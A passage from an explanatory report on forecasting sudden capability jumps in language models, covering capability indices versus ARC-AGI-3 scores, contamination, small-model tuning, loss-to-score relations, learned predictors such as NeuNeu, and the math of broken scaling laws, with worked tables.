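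They also repeated the component analysis on their own data. Three components again captured about 95 percent of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. This complicates the earlier law, because a developer can't extrapolate the other two to a larger model if they don't follow compute, and the formula for three-digit subtraction depends heavily on the third.

### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

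A broad average can rise steadily while an ability that a forecaster cares about jumps. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on at least four tests, from a pool of over three dozen, into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year.

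Scores on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, rose sharply within six months. The test is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, has shown that people can solve every game. According to its paper on the test, the best model scored 0.50 percent at the launch in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent and called the model "a noticeable step-function change".

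| Model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7 |

A steep sigmoid could reconcile the two trends. If the index measures general capability and ARC-AGI-3 scores rise with it along such a curve, steady progress on the index would produce a sudden rise on the test. But the curve would have been hard to forecast with. A sigmoid through Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol gives 57 percent at an index of 167, close to the actual result, while one through Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 gives 94 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same index, so the index can't explain why one scored four times as high as the other. In March, every model scored near zero, so there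 was no slope to fit.

Test conditions also affect how large a jump appears. The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. With a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Mixing the two harnesses overstates the jump between the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much such settings could change GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

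Both series are trends over calendar time, not controlled experiments on scale. The models come from different companies and differ in data, training methods and how long they reason before answering, as well as in compute, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from larger training runs. Epoch AI calls a forward projection of its index a "naive forecast". Progress on the index may also have sped up. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch AI's data, has since shown a best score of 174, and the extra 7 points would take six months at the old rate.

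### Weaknesses of pooled data

Public test scores can be misleading because test questions leak into training data, a problem called contamination. Ruan and colleagues say their law doesn't account for it. If a family's training data included the MMLU questions, its S will be too high, and so will the forecast for any new task. If the new task itself is contaminated, the family will score higher on it than its S implies.

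Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by checking whether models released after the competition did better on it than their scores on an older set of problems would predict. Across 90 models they found a small gain, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.15). This makes a large effect on that test unlikely, but a modest one is still possible, and the result provides little evidence about other tests.

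Developers can also train a model for a type of test without showing it the test's questions. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions will do better on MMLU than an equally knowledgeable one that wasn't. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can make scores look more predictable and models from different years harder to compare. If newer models get more of this training, the fitted curve partly reflects a change in how developers train their models.

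The models in a pool aren't independent, either. Many were trained on overlapping web text, and some were made by training another model further, as CodeLlama was from Llama-2. Many leaderboard entries share a base model. Seventy-seven models therefore provide less information than 77 independent experiments would, and error ranges that treat the models as independent are probably too narrow.

Shared habits can also create links between skills that have little to do with each other. In the published formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. If a model had a predicted subtraction score of 80 percent, lowering its XWinograd score by 10 points and changing nothing else would reduce the prediction to 11 percent. A developer who cut back on foreign-language text could therefore get a much lower forecast without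 making the model any worse at arithmetic. The link holds only if new models have roughly the same mix of skills as the old ones.

Pooled data are least useful for a skill that no existing model has because, as with the loss thresholds, scores that are all at the floor don't show where a rise would begin. When Ruan and colleagues moved to a harder set of tests, they kept only those on which some open models already scored clearly above a trivial level. They also had to raise the cutoff to include enough of these models in the fit.

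The components have the same limitation. A standard test on which all the models score zero adds no variation, so the analysis gives it no weight, even if it measures exactly the skill that the next model will gain. Ruan and colleagues found a milder case in a task on writing words in the phonetic alphabet. Their forecast predicted the general rise but not its shape, possibly because none of the eight standard tests covered the skill.

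## Badly tuned small models: failures caused by the experiment itself

A developer that trains all its small models with one recipe avoids the problems of mixing model families, but its results can still be misleading. Scores and losses also depend on choices other than scale, such as the learning rate, the text used to measure the loss and the format of the questions. Poor choices can hide a real trend or create a false one.

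### How often a simple law fits

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, which came from models of several sizes trained on several collections of text. They tested whether each task's score had a straight-line relationship with validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training, after a simple transformation of the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 percent.

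The other 28 tasks failed in five ways. On some, scores got worse as the loss improved, and on others they changed direction. Some scores were very noisy, and some showed no trend. The last group, which the paper calls breakthrough tasks, followed an S-shaped curve.

The OLMo ladder forecasts used S-shaped curves, so a task in the last group may still be predictable. The 39 percent is the success rate of one simple formula on one set of models, and a more flexible method might do better. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that scaling laws are unreliable under current practice and that better techniques may fix this.

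They also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, a set of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, but among models with the same loss on program code, those trained on C4 scored higher. Both comparisons used the same models and the same CoQA scores. A likely reason for the reversal is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so training on it lowers the loss on code without improving conversation to the same degree.

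Test details mattered too. Two studies trained models on some of the same text and used ten of the same tests, but differed in architecture, prompts and sometimes the number of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, one study's scores followed a clean scaling law, while the other's changed direction. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A version of the testing software contained wrong answers for a third test, Social IQa, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left that test out of their analysis.

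### Why small models need more tuning

Before training, a developer chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates). Bad settings raise the final loss. If they raise it by different amounts for models of different sizes, the developer will mistake an effect of tuning for an effect of scale.

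Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that poor tuning explains why many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, and tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters at each size. They fitted the usual loss formula to the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and used the 268-million-parameter model as the final test. That model was about 8 times larger than the largest one used in the fit and trained on about 8 times as much text, so it used about 64 times as much compute.

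They then repeated the fit with fewer combinations, keeping only the best result at each size. The last column of the table shows what they found. The middle columns show the chance that random search finds no good setting. A setting is good if its loss is within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable. (Bits per character measures loss in a way that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.) The chances follow from the shares of good settings reported by Lourie and colleagues, which are 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million.

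| Settings tried at each size | Chance of finding no good setting, 4 million parameters | Chance of finding no good setting, 134 million parameters | Scaling law fitted to the four smallest sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 27% | not visible |
| 16 | 27% | 0.5% | not yet reliable |
| 64 | 0.5% | close to 0 | visible but imprecise |
| 256 | close to 0 | close to 0 | accurate |

An accurate law requires settings that give a loss far less than 0.1 bits per character above the best. With the full search, the law's error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.0045 bits per character.

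Other choices mattered less than the number of settings per model size. With only four settings per size, there was no recognisable law. Different ways of counting parameters gave similar laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared forecast error by 98 percent, but the law was recognisable without it.

The difficulty of the search depends on how many hyperparameters really matter. Near the best settings, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from them, and only a few directions have much effect. If γ directions matter, the share of settings with an extra loss below δ is proportional to δ^(γ/2). The best of M random tries typically falls in about the top 1/M of settings, so

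extra loss of the best run ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow. By their calculation, which ignores random noise between runs, a search that takes about 14 runs when γ is 1 takes 100 when γ is 2 and nearly 900 when γ is 3. Trying the same few settings at every size therefore tends to leave the smallest models the worst tuned, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

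Mistakes like this can be expensive. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues report that developers who followed the earlier advice trained several large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to how each study counted parameters, how slowly it raised the learning rate at the start of training and whether it tuned hyperparameters separately at each model size.

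Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at small sizes. If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, compute grows with the square of parameter count. One run with a billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of the four smallest sizes uses about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run.

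These results concern the loss, so they don't show that better tuning would make the 28 irregular tasks predictable. Lourie and colleagues found that the relation between loss and test score can be irregular even when the loss closely follows a scaling law. They also kept the random seed fixed, which leaves out variation between otherwise identical runs.

### Why a good fit still extrapolates poorly

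Even with good tuning, forecasts from small models have a second, statistical limit. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws gave similar predictions near the data but diverged at larger scales. They differed mainly in the irreducible loss, the term E in the loss formula. Small models' losses are still far above that level, so it is hard to estimate from them.

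Two invented curves show the effect. Let x be training compute, with the smallest run as 1:

Curve A: loss = 1.5 + 2.5x^(−0.111)

Curve B: loss = 2.0 + 2.0x^(−0.151)

| Training compute, x | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | none |
| 10 | 3.44 | 3.41 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 | none |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.04 | 2.25 | 10% |
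| Unlimited | 1.50 | 2.00 | 33% |

Suppose the developer's small runs cover the range from 1 to 100. The curves differ by at most 0.7 percent in that range, so slightly imperfect tuning could make either one look like the better fit. Suppose also that a capability appears when the loss falls to 2.3. Reaching that loss takes about 290 times the compute of the largest small run on curve A, and about 3,000 times on curve B. The developer would be uncertain by a factor of ten about the compute needed for the capability to appear, even though it knows the exact loss threshold and the loss has no sharp breaks.

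If the developer knew the irreducible loss, it could subtract it and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and errors would grow more slowly. By Lourie and colleagues' formula for this case, with four sizes, each double the last, a 1 percent error at the largest size moves the forecast by 1 percent at the next doubling. It moves the forecast by 4 percent after eleven doublings, which would take a 34-million-parameter model to about 70 billion. Errors at the two ends of the fitted range change the forecast most, and errors near the middle change it little. A developer with a fixed amount of compute should therefore run many searches at the smallest size, where each takes little compute, but use most of its compute at the largest. Lourie and colleagues derive this plan but haven't tested it.

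OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss seems to be an exception, since it reportedly succeeded at an extrapolation factor of 10,000 or more. But its small models were probably much larger than the 34-million-parameter models, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each. Even if GPT-4 had needed no more compute than GPT-3, 1/10,000 of that would be 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over 100 times as much. The extra compute probably helped, because a loss curve that has already begun to level off gives a better estimate of where it will end.

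### Comparing designs without forecasting a capability

A developer choosing between two designs may not need a long forecast. Lourie and colleagues propose comparing how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. This relies on the claim that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when they have equal loss.

If that is true, each capability depends on the loss in the same way for both designs, perhaps with a sudden jump at some threshold. If one design reaches every loss with half the compute of the other, it will also reach every capability with half the compute, whether the threshold is at a loss of 2.3 or 1.9. The developer can therefore pick the better design without knowing where the threshold is, but still won't know when the capability will appear.

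Much of the evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used over 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the right answers to test questions. Changing the model's size, context length (how much text it can take in at once) or optimiser settings had almost no effect on this relation. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, had little effect, but changing the training data moved the whole curve.

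Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, show the difference. Llama and Mamba are very different architectures, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Architecture | Training text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on answers to five tests | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
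| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on C4 has a much higher loss on MMLU answers. Switching between Llama and Mamba while keeping the same training text makes a far smaller difference.

This is why the method fails when the data change. A new mixture of text can improve the average loss by making the model better at things a test doesn't measure, or improve the test score while barely changing the average loss. The loss is then an unreliable guide to the score, and on most of the 46 tasks the score itself doesn't follow a simple law. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for comparing models, not datasets. A developer that improves its data between the small runs and the target model can't rely on the method either.

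Even with fixed data, models with equal loss don't always have equal capability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, which doesn't determine accuracy, as the multiple-choice results showed. Lourie and colleagues measured accuracy and found that two architectures followed a common trend, but only on tests that small models can partly do. Their finding therefore doesn't cover abilities that small models don't yet show.

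Models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in downstream performance. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models can outperform smaller ones at the same loss, and that the training algorithm can make a difference even within one architecture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, designed an optimiser to produce such a difference. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over many sources of text, and the result may be far from the best parameters for any one source. Their optimiser favours updates that help several sources at once, which brings the best parameters for each source closer together. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it improved GSM8K accuracy by up to 15 percent and HumanEval accuracy by 4 percent, with nearly the same pretraining loss.

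Mayilvahanan and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, since they tested only conventional training methods. The correspondence looks like a useful pattern among those methods, but a developer who changes the optimiser should check it again.

### A worked comparison of two architectures

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to put normalisation layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle it. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. The original 2017 design put them after the step that adds each block's output to its input (post-norm). Later designs moved them to the start of the block (pre-norm), which made training more stable.

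They trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 to 512 settings at each size. By their figures, this took as much compute as four to five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and pre-norm reached a lower loss for the same compute across the range they tested.

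Beyond that range, which design came out ahead depended on whether the two shared the same irreducible loss. If they did, pre-norm stayed ahead, but if each had its own value, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm because it performs better where they have data and is easier to tune. The field had already reached the same conclusion, and they knew this beforehand, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct answer to an open question would be.

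### Replacing the formula with a learned predictor

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast test scores, because no simple formula fits every task. NeuNeu takes a model's test scores so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 words of held-out text. It estimates the model's score later in training, with a range of uncertainty.

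NeuNeu learned from 9,504 score curves, one for each of 66 tests on 144 public training runs. The runs covered 24 datasets and six model sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20 percent of a new run, NeuNeu forecast the scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. Its 80 percent ranges contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time.

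NeuNeu also generalized to unfamiliar models and tests. The new runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. On these unfamiliar families, the fixed formulas made errors about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. On 13 tests withheld from its training, NeuNeu still beat S-shaped curves fitted to those tests. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, against 63.7 percent for the S-shaped curves.

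The experimenters gave the S-shaped curves one advantage, the true future loss. But the curves did not use the new run's early scores, and for each test they applied the same relation between loss and score across all 24 datasets. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this relation should change with the data. A version of NeuNeu that used only the early scores achieved about 90 percent of the full improvement, so much of the gain may come from better information rather than a more flexible formula. Flexibility and relevant training probably matter too, since a general-purpose predictor of learning curves also used the early scores and did only about as well as the S-shaped curves.

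The remaining 10 percent of the improvement came from the individual word probabilities. When given their average instead, the predictor did no better than with the scores alone, which fits the earlier point that an average loss can hide changes in particular skills.

NeuNeu is seriously limited as a way to forecast a jump in a planned model, because it needs the first fifth of that model's own training run. It therefore can't inform the decision to start the run, and it extrapolates by a factor of at most five. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, where a model chooses among given answers, and not on tasks such as writing code. They report average errors over whole runs, which could be low even if the predictor missed an occasional late jump. When a score is still at chance after the first fifth of training, the forecast must rest on the word probabilities and on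 how similar curves behaved in earlier runs.

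## Four-digit addition: why a sharp break is hard to locate in advance

NeuNeu handles irregular curves by replacing the usual formula with a neural network. A developer can instead keep a formula and make it more flexible. A plain power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it can't describe a score that stays flat and then improves quickly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several straight lines with smooth bends, an idea they took from astrophysics. They call each bend a break.

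Their formula describes many jumps well once some models have passed them. It is much less useful for locating a jump in advance, for a reason that follows from the formula itself.

### A scaling law with breaks

With one break, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c f)

Here y is a measure for which lower is better, such as loss or error rate, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as compute, parameters or training examples. The constant a is the value that y approaches with unlimited scale, so y − a is the reducible error, the part that more scale can remove. The constants b and c₀ set the height and slope of the first straight line. If the smallest models only guess, c₀ is zero and the first line is flat.

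The other three constants describe the break. Its location is d, the change in slope is c, and its sharpness is f. A smaller f means a sharper break. Each further break adds another bracketed factor to the formula, with its own three constants.

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve follows the first line. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c), so the slope is steeper by c. Most of the change happens while x grows by a factor of about 100^f, which is 10 for f = 0.5 and 1.6 for f = 0.1.

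The table shows two invented curves with a flat start, c = 2 and d = 1,000.

| Training examples | Reducible error, f = 0.5 (% of starting value) | Reducible error, f = 0.1 (% of starting value) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| 500 | 80.0 | 99.98 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 87.1 |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 4,000 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

The two curves end in nearly the same place, but a developer who stopped at 500 examples would see a clear improvement on the first and none on the second.

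### The record on breaks already passed

Caballero and colleagues compared their broken law with four simpler formulas on a benchmark of 72 image-classification tasks and 20 language tasks from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). The simplest of the four was a plain power law, and the most flexible was M4, an S-shaped curve that can stay near the guessing level before the error falls. The broken law gave the most accurate forecast on 69 percent of the image tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks. The next best formula was most accurate on 14 and 10 percent.

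Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fit each formula to results from up to half of the largest amount of training data and test it on the rest, so the forecasts extend to at most twice the data used for fitting. Counting wins also leaves out the margins. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the broken law's errors were between about 0.4 and 1.3 percent. On five of the 18 tasks from Caltech101, a smaller set, its errors were roughly 15 to 20 percent, and a plain power law did better on all five.

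Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, repeated the comparison with more data and reported average errors. They also tested their own method, a neural network that learned to extrapolate by training on 1.6 million artificial curves.

| Curves | M4, average error (%) | Broken law, average error (%) | Learned predictor, average error (%) |
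|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Language (44) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Training runs of large language models (192) | 4.1 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Double descent (16) | 9.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

On images, the broken law's advantage almost disappears. On the training runs, it was the worst of the five formulas. It did much better than M4 on double descent, because M4's curve can only move in one direction. The extra constants seem to help when a curve has an unusual shape, but otherwise they probably make the fit less reliable.

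Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *RoboJEPA*, where they trained models to predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. They fitted several formulas to the prediction errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then tested the formulas on models with 4 and 8 billion. On two test sets, the broken power law was off by 0.0010 and 0.0018, about half as much as a plain power law. A formula whose slope changes steadily with compute, with no distinct break, was off by less, 0.0006 and 0.0014.

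None of this shows that the formula can find a break in advance. Unless they state otherwise, Caballero and colleagues plot fits to points on or near a break and extend those fits to larger scales. One of their forecasts reaches scales over 100,000 times larger than any in the fit. Such a forecast works if the last straight line continues to those scales, but would fail if there were another sharp break before them.

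Lee and colleagues limited their predictor in this way on purpose. Some of their artificial curves fall, then bend and fall faster. They never trained the predictor to forecast such a bend from the points before it, because almost anything could happen after those points, and training it to try would make its other forecasts worse.

### Four-digit addition

Four-digit addition is the most informative case for jumps. Caballero and colleagues trained a very small, single-block transformer on between 144 and 1,008 examples. At each dataset size, they averaged more than 1,000 runs with different seeds. The break came at about 415 examples, where the curve changed from one power law to a steeper one.

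Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. By then, a developer would already have passed the break by a factor of 1.7, and the forecast extended at most another factor of 1.4. Each run took under two hours on one graphics processor, but the thousand runs for a single point on the curve could take up to 2,000 hours.

To see how much of this was due to noise, they repeated the exercise with points calculated from the fitted formula, which imitates having infinitely many runs. The fit no longer needed points well past the break, but it still needed points up to about 415, almost exactly at the break, so it couldn't forecast the break from well below it.

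In principle, the earlier points in this simulation could still contain information about the break, because exact values of such a smooth formula over any stretch of x, however short, determine the whole curve. But a fitting program works with limited precision, and a sharp break has almost no effect on the curve well below it.

The usual way to choose the number of breaks, suggested by Caballero and colleagues, is to hold out the largest few points from the fit and keep the number that predicts them best. If every point lies well below a sharp break, a formula with no break will predict the held-out points about as well as any other, so the procedure gives the developer no reason to include a break.

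A formula with one break also has six constants to estimate. OpenAI tested GPT-3 at eight sizes, and Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to results from the seven smallest to predict the performance of the largest. This worked on some tasks, but on many others the results varied so much between seeds that the fit would have needed considerably more than seven points.

They draw three conclusions about the limits of prediction. If a break is sharp enough, a perfect forecast requires data up to some minimum scale, however many runs the developer averages. If a sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, no existing method can extrapolate past it. If a sharp break lies well below the largest models in the fit, data from before the break are often useless for predicting what follows. But in some of their examples, only one point lay beyond the final break, and the earlier points made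 an accurate forecast possible.

### How faint a break is from below

A short calculation shows how little a sharp break affects the curve below it. It follows from the formula, but the estimates here are not a published result. Subtracting a from both sides and taking logarithms gives

ln(y − a) = ln b − c₀ ln x − c f ln(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

The first two terms on the right are the straight line the curve would follow without a break. The last term is the effect of the break, and a developer has to detect this term to know that a break is coming.

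Suppose c = 2 and a developer's largest run is at half the break's scale, so x/d = 0.5. If f = 0.5, the last term is ln(1.25), or 0.22, so the reducible error is 20 percent below the straight line. If f = 0.1, the term is 0.2 × ln(1 + 1/1,024), or 0.000195, so the error is about 0.02 percent below the line.

Suppose the reducible error varies by 1 percent between runs. The average of n runs then has a standard error of 1 percent divided by the square root of n. An effect of 0.02 percent equals two standard errors when n is about 10,500, whereas the smooth break needs only one run. The table gives the number of runs needed at other distances, all with c = 2 and 1 percent noise.

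| Largest run, as a share of the break's scale | Runs needed, f = 0.5 | Runs needed, f = 0.2 | Runs needed, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 10,500 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 2,600 | 11 billion |
| 1/10 | 4 | 25 million | 10¹⁸ |

The numbers grow so fast because, well below the break, ln(1 + u) is close to u, and the effect is approximately

c f (x/d)^(1/f)

Halving x divides this by 2^(1/f). If f = 0.5, the divisor is 4, so the developer needs 16 times as many runs. If f = 0.1, the divisor is 1,024, so the developer needs about a million times as many.

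More runs therefore give very little extra warning of a sharp break. With 1 percent noise and 1,000 runs at one scale, about as many as in the addition experiment, a developer could detect the f = 0.1 break at 56 percent of the scale where it occurs. With a million runs, the developer could detect it at 40 percent. Even the smooth f = 0.5 break is hard to detect over the distances developers care about. Detecting it at a hundredth of its scale would take 40,000 runs.

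These figures are optimistic. Two standard errors is a weak standard, and a break whose expected effect just meets it would fall short in about half of all experiments. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows all the other constants, and small errors in them matter, as they do for the smooth loss laws. An error of 0.001 in the starting slope c₀ changes the predicted reducible error by 0.23 percent over a tenfold range of x, which is more than ten times the effect of the sharp break at half the scale where it occurs. This is less of a problem for a skill at the floor, because the developer knows that the starting slope is zero and what score guessing gives.

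Repeating small runs is also an expensive way to get this information. If the cost of a run is proportional to x, then 10,500 runs at half the break's scale cost as much as 2,625 runs at twice its scale. A single run at twice its scale would show that the reducible error had fallen by three quarters. When the break is that close, the developer would do better to train a larger model, but it can't know beforehand that the break is close.

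### Location and size

Detecting a break isn't the same as locating it. Suppose the developer has measured an effect g at a scale x well below the break. Setting g equal to the approximation above and solving for d gives

d ≈ x × (c f/g)^f

If the developer knows the break's smoothness f but not its size c, the inferred location varies as c^f. Assuming a break four times as large doubles the inferred location when f = 0.5, but raises it by only 15 percent when f = 0.1. A smooth break is therefore easy to detect but hard to locate accurately without knowing its size. An error in the assumed size has little effect on the inferred location of a sharp break, but such a break is very hard to detect.

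The next table shows two pairs of invented curves. The two curves in each pair have the same approximate effect below the break. The starting value is again 100.

| Training examples | Smooth (f = 0.5), c = 2, d = 1,000 | Smooth (f = 0.5), c = 0.5, d = 500 | Sharp (f = 0.1), c = 2, d = 1,000 | Sharp (f = 0.1), c = 0.5, d = 871 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
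| 1,000 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 87.1 | 92.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 29.5 |

Up to 100 examples, the two smooth curves differ by less than 0.02 percentage points. A developer could easily tell that the error had begun to fall, but not whether the break was at 500 or 1,000 examples. By 10,000 examples, the reducible error has fallen by 99 percent on one curve and 78 percent on the other.

Measurements at several scales don't fully solve this. The approximate effect grows as x^(1/f), so we can estimate f from its growth and c f d^(−1/f) from its size. But many pairs of c and d give the same value of c f d^(−1/f), and only the small difference between ln(1 + u) and u can distinguish them. For the smooth break with c = 2, this difference is about 3 percent at half the break's scale, which a few runs could detect, but only 0.005 percent at a tenth of the scale. Detecting that with 1 percent noise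 would take 160,000 runs.

With the sharp curves, by contrast, a developer that somehow measured the 0.02 percent effect at 500 examples could place the break between 871 and 1,000 examples, even with a fourfold uncertainty in c. But it still could not tell whether 10,000 examples would leave 1 percent of the reducible error or 30 percent.

Even the predicted location of the break is reliable only if the developer knows f. With c = 2 and the same measured effect, the break comes at 1,000 examples if f = 0.1, but at about 2,300 if f = 0.2. To estimate f, the developer has to measure the effect at a second scale, and the effect is even weaker at any smaller scale.

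This probably explains part of the gap between 415 and 720 examples in the addition experiment. Points at the break can show where the curve bends, but with noisy data, measuring the new slope requires points beyond the break.

### Varying several inputs at once

A developer can scale inputs separately, for example by training a small model for a long time or a large one briefly, and one of these might reach the break with little compute. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken scaling law to several inputs, such as parameters, training steps, dataset size and learning rate.

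With two inputs, N parameters and D training tokens, a break is a line instead of a single point. It contains every combination for which

N^p × D^q = d

The exponents p and q are fitted constants. The full formula adds terms for overfitting, badly chosen hyperparameters and bottlenecks, where a shortage of one input limits performance no matter how much the developer increases the others.

The unified law gave the best forecast on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three of the five formulas it was compared with were simplified versions of it, so these results mostly show that the extra terms are useful. When Zholus and colleagues tried it on their robot models, its errors were 0.0014 and 0.0057, and the second was larger than a plain power law's. However, they used compute as the only input, so their test could not show the unified law's main advantage.

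Caballero and colleagues tested a sharp jump using sparse parity, a task that Barak, Edelman and colleagues had studied in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). A network receives a random string of n bits and must determine whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even, without being told which bits matter. The test used n = 40 and k = 4, which allows 91,390 possible sets of bits. A network that relied on three of the right bits and one wrong one would still do no better than chance, so a nearly correct choice of bits does not raise its score.

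They varied the network's width and the length of training, and ran each combination over 100 times. The loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, yet the fitted formula extrapolated the results accurately. In one test it extrapolated tenfold in more than one input at once. They also fitted the formula to different numbers of points, from 9 to 900, and report that a small number was enough.

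In a noiseless simulation like the one for addition, the formula extrapolated past a break only if the break was close enough to the convex hull of the fitted points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The paper doesn't give a threshold for this distance. In the one-input formula, the effect of a break shrinks exponentially with distance on a logarithmic axis, at a rate set by f. The points should therefore need to come closer to a sharper break.

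Varying the inputs can reduce the compute needed to reach a break only if p and q differ. Training compute is about 6ND, so if p and q are equal, every point on the break has the same value of ND and takes the same compute. Suppose p is twice q and the break lies where N²D = 10²⁶. A model with 10⁸ parameters needs 10¹⁰ tokens to reach it, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model with 10⁹ parameters needs only 10⁸ tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The larger model gets there with a tenth of the compute, provided that the shortage of data doesn't hold it back first.

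A developer won't know p and q until it has seen the break somewhere, but it can train models of varied shapes in the hope that one reaches the break early. Sparse parity looks like a favourable case. Barak and colleagues found that networks with only ten hidden units could learn it for n up to 30, so a developer could look for the jump by training a small network for longer.

Results from larger models are less encouraging. Zholus and colleagues tested models on a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes an object towards a target. No model, whatever its size, succeeded until its training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. The two OLMo target models also needed nearly the same compute as each other before their scores on lettered multiple-choice questions rose. Each result rests on only two or three model sizes, but we would expect both if p and q were about equal. In that case, varying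 the inputs gives the developer more data but does not reduce the compute needed to reach the break.

### Information from outside the score curve

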